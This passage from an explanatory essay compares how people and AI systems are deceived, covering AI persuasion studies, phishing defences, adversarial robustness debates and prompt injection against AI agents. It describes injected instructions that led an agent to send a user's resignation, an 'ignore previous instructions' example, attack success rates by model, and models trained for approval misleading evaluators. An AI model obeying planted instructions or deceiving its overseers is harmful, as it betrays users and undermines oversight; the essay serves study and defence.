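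AI can also help detect phishing. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flags 15% of genuine emails would still flag none of 18 about 5% of the time. The phishing emails were also not written to evade this model. A determined attacker could test messages against the filter first, or try to give it hostile instructions.

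### AI persuasion

A phishing email may need only one click, but many deceptions depend on a longer conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasive conversations in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

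Models simply told to be persuasive shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and those told to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point. Personalisation probably matters more in phishing because a personal detail makes the sender seem genuine. In a political argument, it only helps the model choose what to say.

The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, much as Dezfouli and colleagues had used simulated players. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

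*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
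|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a separate test, people could give a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

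AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the models mainly gave people more of what already persuades them, and makes it unlikely that they had found a peculiar flaw in human judgement, like KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones.

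Changing one's mind after hearing an argument can be reasonable, but participants were poor at recognising false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Those figures compare two kinds of persuader, so they do not show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general. Time had a larger effect. The change in opinion caused by AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later.

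### Defences that do not depend on noticing

If some people will always be fooled, an organisation can try to limit what they can give away. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study of 7,700 people, recommends planning on the assumption that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

A hardware security key is a small device that proves a user's identity to a website. Its cryptographic reply is valid only for the web address that requested it, so a fake site cannot use the reply to log in to the real one. Passkeys work the same way but can be stored on a phone or computer. A one-time code is not tied to an address, so the fake site that deceived Hunt could pass his code straight to Mailchimp. Hunt says a phishing-resistant login would have prevented the theft, but Mailchimp did not offer one.

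Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during its investigation. People who choose to use keys may be more careful than others, but the internet company Cloudflare required all its employees to use them when it was attacked in 2022. At least 76 employees received fake login messages and three entered their passwords, but the attackers could not get in without the keys.

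Keys protect the login but not everything that happens after it. VentureBeat (2026) reports that npm had made phishing-resistant logins mandatory before the axios attack. The attackers bypassed this requirement with a stolen token, a stored credential that lets a program act for a user without a new login.

In a call-back check, an employee who receives a request for money or access calls the supposed sender on a number already on file. The SEC failed to make this kind of independent check on Madoff's trades. A call-back check works however convincing the request is, but it fails if the employee uses contact details from the message itself or skips the check to save time. Measured results are scarce, and realistic trials can be disruptive. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues had planned another simulated email that imitated a request from its chief executive, but cancelled it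 because it caused confusion.

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before a payment or software release goes ahead. If a deception fools each person 5.67% of the time, independently, it fools both only 0.32% of the time. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against different pairs still has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. With three independent approvers, that chance falls to 17%. In practice the risk is higher, because one convincing story can fool everyone and a busy colleague may approve whatever the first person has accepted.

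An attacker can also become one of the approvers. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after making useful contributions for more than two years and becoming a trusted maintainer.

The axios attack also showed that the second person may lack the authority to intervene. Datadog Security Labs (2026) explains that the maintainer who responded had fewer permissions than the hijacked account and could not revoke its access. He had to ask npm to remove the harmful versions while the attackers were still deleting warnings.

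## The dispute over what human fallibility implies

Hardly anyone disputes that capable people can be deceived, but researchers draw different lessons from it. Some treat human vision as proof that robust machines are possible. Others infer from human gullibility that capable minds are exploitable unless something special protects them. Still others think robustness has to be achieved separately from capability, or that a mind can do well without it. One person can hold more than one of these views.

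### Human vision as proof of possibility

Optimists use the brain as an existence proof for robust machines. They argue that people correctly classify photographs with tiny perturbations that fool ordinary networks, and that a machine could in principle work as the brain does. If both are true, a machine can be as robust as a person. Some optimists also expect machines to reach that robustness simply by becoming more capable, which the argument does not establish.

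Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, defends a strong version of the first premise. Fort wrote in 2024 that no small change to a picture of a cat would make people mistake it for a rocket. Fort disagrees with others who had suggested that such changes exist and stay hidden only because nobody can compute gradients for the brain. Fort also doubts that adversarial training can make networks as robust as people, because it removes errors one at a time and there are too many possible images to cover.

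Fort therefore borrowed from biology. The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) feeds each image to a network at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from several of its layers. Fort reported robustness at least equal to the best published results, with no adversarial training and 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Perturbations designed to fool the network also looked meaningful to people, which is often a sign of real robustness.

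A less favourable outside test, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), found that the original tests suffered from gradient masking, in which a defence gives the attacker misleading gradients, so attacks fail even though damaging perturbations exist. It concluded that the defence is not highly robust in the worst case. Fort replied in the 2025 *Note on Implementation Errors* that the attackers' code had let perturbations exceed the agreed budget. He said some robustness remained when the perturbations stayed within it, though the two sides still disagree about how much.

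One disputed defence does not refute the argument, since engineers may have copied the wrong part of the brain or copied it badly. The argument's premise about people is a bigger problem, because larger perturbations often led people to name a different animal from the one in the original photograph. The premise still looks right for very small perturbations, which have shifted human choices by only a few percentage points. But those attacks had no access to the brain's gradients, so no experiment has tested Fort's stronger claim that harmful perturbations do not exist.

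Human vision shows that robustness is possible, but the expectation that machines will become robust as they improve needs separate support. Birds prove that flight is possible, but this doesn't mean that trains will fly if they get faster. Human vision also doesn't prove that a mind can resist other kinds of attack, such as fraud. Someone who would never mistake a banana for a crocodile may still give a password to a fake website.

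### Exploitable by default

The research nonprofit FAR.AI made the pessimistic case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). As far as its researchers knew, no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Even superhuman Go programs had failed, as had language models, the most general systems of the time. FAR.AI concluded that machine-learning systems are "exploitable by default" and that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind capability.

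Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, extends this reasoning to human values. Dai once thought bad human judgement was like a software bug that appears only in rare cases. The failures of neural networks suggested to Dai that the problem was worse, and that people judge sensibly only in a small range of familiar situations and badly in many of the situations outside it. Dai offers Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness in others, and expects a more powerful optimiser to exploit it further.

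Critics point out that people can reason deliberately, and that this has worked well in circumstances our ancestors never faced. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that confusion when they conflict is a useful warning. But both can be wrong in the same direction. In an old betting con called the wire, the victim liked the con man who recruited him and also had an apparently sound argument for betting. Dai's broader claim is hard to test, because people don't agree on when a value judgement is an error.

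Human beings are also a thin sample of possible minds. Billions of people share one basic brain design and one evolutionary history, so for this purpose they are closer to one case than to billions. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how little one case shows. If every possible share of exploitable minds is equally likely at the outset, and all n kinds of mind examined so far have proved exploitable, the chance that the next kind is exploitable too is

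(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Counting one kind of mind gives 67%, and adding image networks, Go programs and language models as three more kinds raises this to 83%. Even that is generous, because engineers train all three in similar ways, so they are not independent cases. This record supports an expectation of weakness, but it cannot show that every mind is weak.

FAR.AI does not claim that human fallibility rules out adversarial robustness in AI. Its researchers thought an eventual solution more likely than not, giving a 20% chance that someone finds one before transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) arrives, 45% that this happens afterwards and 35% that it never happens. They set a fairly low standard, counting a system as robust if attackers can't in practice use it to cause a catastrophe, even if they can always trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

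Part of their case for pessimism was a "robustness tax". In 2022 a leading defended network classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, a level undefended networks had reached four years earlier. Another defence scored 74% on ordinary photographs and 43% when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The best network on Reznik and colleagues' 2026 list beat those scores by about 6 and 19 points under a limit of the same size. The tests may not have been equally hard, but any trade-off has evidently not stopped both scores from rising. FAR.AI concedes that greater capability often improves robustness, and that people may have weaknesses like those of networks that are harder to find.

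### Robustness as a separate achievement

On another view, performing well on ordinary inputs and resisting attacks are different goals, and learning to do one does not necessarily achieve the other. Exposure to attacks or deliberate design can produce resistance, and on this view a mind will be robust mainly where one of these has made it robust.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment that illustrates the first premise. Justin Gilmer and other researchers trained a network to decide which of two concentric, high-dimensional spheres a point lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most axes, so there were still points it would misclassify.

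The same example also supports the case for capability, because it shows that perfect understanding of a task brings robustness. Anyone who notices that every point lies at one of two distances from the centre has a rule that is both exact and robust. Likewise, a program that had completely solved Go could never lose from a winning position. The dispute is about minds that perform very well without perfect understanding, including every mind that recognises animals or judges strangers.

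Ordinary training can even reward a network for relying on fragile evidence. In an experiment that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a network mislabeled them, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels treated as correct. For example, it might learn "bicycle" from pictures that people saw as birds. The new network still performed well on ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real bicycles, although people don't notice them. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from relying on such patterns, which an attacker can then forge.

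Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, took a position close to this view in a 2018 exchange. He guessed that classifying every slightly altered photograph correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would work with enough of both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", errors that a powerful intelligence could find and that no feasible amount of extra computing would remove.

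*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautiously favours Christiano, partly because attacks on adversarially trained networks have to make changes that mean something to people. For instance, an attack made one such network misread a 9 by deleting part of the loop, which turned the digit into a 4 or a 7. But the researchers who trained the network warned that other kinds of attack might still work, and Go programs trained against one attacker later lost to new ones.

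According to a comment on the essay, a deeper problem is that adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each altered input. With photographs, engineers can limit the size of the change and keep the original label. They have no such limit or label when the question is whether a far-reaching plan is good.

The view that robustness is a separate achievement can be tested. If it is right, a system that has faced attacks should be more robust than an equally capable one that hasn't, especially against attacks like those it has faced. Where resistance has drawbacks, it may fade once the attacks stop, just as reed warblers rejected fewer odd eggs when cuckoos became rarer.

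Two kinds of result would count against this view. The first would be that systems trained only on ordinary tasks resisted newly designed attacks better as they became more capable, until attackers with a fixed budget no longer succeeded. The second would be that prolonged adversarial training protected only against the attacks used in training, which would make Yudkowsky's pessimism look justified. Supporters also need to say in advance what counts as exposure or protective design. Otherwise they could explain any robust mind afterwards by finding some attack in its past, such as the lies people have always told one another.

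### Minds that do not look for their own errors

Some people in debates about AI safety accept that humans are exploitable but think this matters less than it seems. They observe that some inputs would make almost anyone act against their own values, yet most people live by their values tolerably well. They think this is because people do not search for such inputs and often avoid the ones they foresee. Someone who has given up gambling, for example, may walk home by a route that doesn't pass the casino. If so, an AI system could also be safe without resisting every input, as long as it does not seek out inputs that would make it err.

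This explains well why ordinary life goes better than worst-case results suggest, but it assumes that nobody else is searching. A genie might offer a book optimised to convince its reader that it contains the solution to a hard problem. If one possible book in a million is convincing and correct, while one in 10,000 is convincing and wrong, a genie who searches only for a convincing book will deliver a wrong one about 99% of the time. The reader's own restraint does not help, because the genie did the searching.

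Swindlers do some of this searching in real life. AI training that uses one system to score another's outputs does it too, because it favours outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes. FAR.AI considers this risk high for systems trained on a learned model of human approval and lower for systems that only imitate human examples, because their training rewards matching the examples rather than getting a judge's approval.

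Defenders of the relaxed view reply that people can keep inspecting new outputs and correcting the scorer, so it needs to be right only about what the system currently produces, not about everything it could produce. FAR.AI agrees that this helps, but warns that training may find new errors faster than people can correct them, or may teach the system to deceive the people as well. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the worry about deception, since their evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the models had been trained for approval. The relaxed view is therefore most plausible where outside pressure is weak or people can spot mistakes quickly.

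### Unequal access to people and machines

All these arguments compare people with machines, and attackers have far better access to machines. Anyone with a copy of a model can attack it, reset it so that it keeps no memory of the attempt, and try again as often as their computing budget allows. A person remembers a failed trick and may warn others, and an experimenter can't return a volunteer to their state before the test.

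As with phishing emails sent to many employees, if n independent tries each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this probability when p is 1 in 10,000.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Suppose a person and a model each fail on 1 in 10,000 adversarial inputs. A researcher who tests the person once will almost certainly see no failure, while one who tests the model 10,000 times will probably see at least one. The person will look more robust, although the only difference is the number of tries. Testing 100 volunteers once each would still give only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a study would need about 30,000 tries without a failure.

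This calculation understates the inequality, because attackers also learn from each try. They can practise in private on a copy of a model and then use only the attack that worked, so the real target fails the first time it is attacked. They cannot do this with a bank clerk, because a person cannot be copied.

Much of the evidence that people are more robust is therefore weaker than it looks, although attackers' greater access to models does not prove that people have hidden weaknesses. The gap in access is smaller for a swindler who can make a first attempt on each of thousands of strangers, but strangers, unlike copies of a model, differ from one another.

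### Hostile instructions and social engineering

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, face attacks that resemble the ones people face at work. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in emails or web pages to redirect an agent that reads them. In *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025), OpenAI described prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

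OpenAI developed the comparison in two later statements. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It also describes how OpenAI uses its better access to the agent for defence. An AI attacker proposes an attack, watches how a simulated copy of the agent reasons and acts, and revises the attack several times. One resulting attack led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to resist these attacks.

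In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that cruder attacks became less effective as models grew smarter, and that attackers responded by adopting social engineering. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps the refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it adds that using such a model will not always be practical or affordable. OpenAI is predicting that capability brings robustness, but it offers no measurements of people to support this.

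Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, stress the differences between people and AI. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. Almost any worker would refuse. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this to three layers of defence: general instincts about what is normal and risky, social knowledge of whom to trust, and workplace procedures such as asking a manager. They say people also have an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong.

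Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models lack these layers. A model receives everything as text through the same channel, whether from its owner or a stranger, and training encourages it to answer confidently and to please. They call current models "far more gullible than people". They acknowledge that people get fooled all the time, and mention a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees.

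Their account explains well why a trick that would never work on a person can work on a model. But they rely on examples and do not compare success rates. One of their three layers is part of the restaurant, not the worker's mind, and a developer can also give an agent a manager to consult. The interruption reflex is unreliable too. The security researcher Troy Hunt carried on although his password manager had not recognised the fake site.

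The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that employers can train people to resist social engineering, whereas prompt injection is a technical flaw for OpenAI to fix. It argues that equating the two shifts responsibility onto users. The point about responsibility is fair, but the contrast between trainable people and flawed technology is doubtful. Phishing training at UC San Diego Health barely reduced clicks, and developers have achieved much larger reductions by training models against attacks.

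People still have an advantage over models, in that a trick that fools one employee often fails on the next. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on millions.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those of early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which attackers had 15 tries per scenario. They succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable, but OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from capability.

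Comparing models of different capability from one developer is more informative. In July 2026, Anthropic published these success rates for attacks on its models with additional safeguards turned off. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, with extended thinking | Without extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
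| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, although Anthropic ranks it below its Opus and Mythos models in capability. Attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, since it was associated with a much higher attack success rate for Opus 4.8 and a slightly lower one for Opus 5. These results fit the view that robustness is a separate achievement from capability. They are not conclusive, because attacks developed against one model may transfer poorly to another, and Sonnet 5 may have been less like the models the attackers had practised on.

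Some AI agents have come close to resisting attacks completely. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed every time. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, there would be a 55% chance that all 6,000 would fail. Willison still advises against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

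An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%. If each try had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have passed 78.6% by the eighth try. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to attack while others withstood all 200 tries, so assuming that tries are independent can greatly overstate how much repeated attempts help.

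Resistance to one kind of deception also does not guarantee resistance to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. Yet Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation, which social engineers commonly use, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

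None of these figures has a human score to compare it with. To test OpenAI's prediction that the most intelligent models will outdo people, researchers could give human assistants the same inboxes, tasks and planted requests. They would need many assistants and should compare only first attempts, because a person who has caught one attack will be watching for the next.
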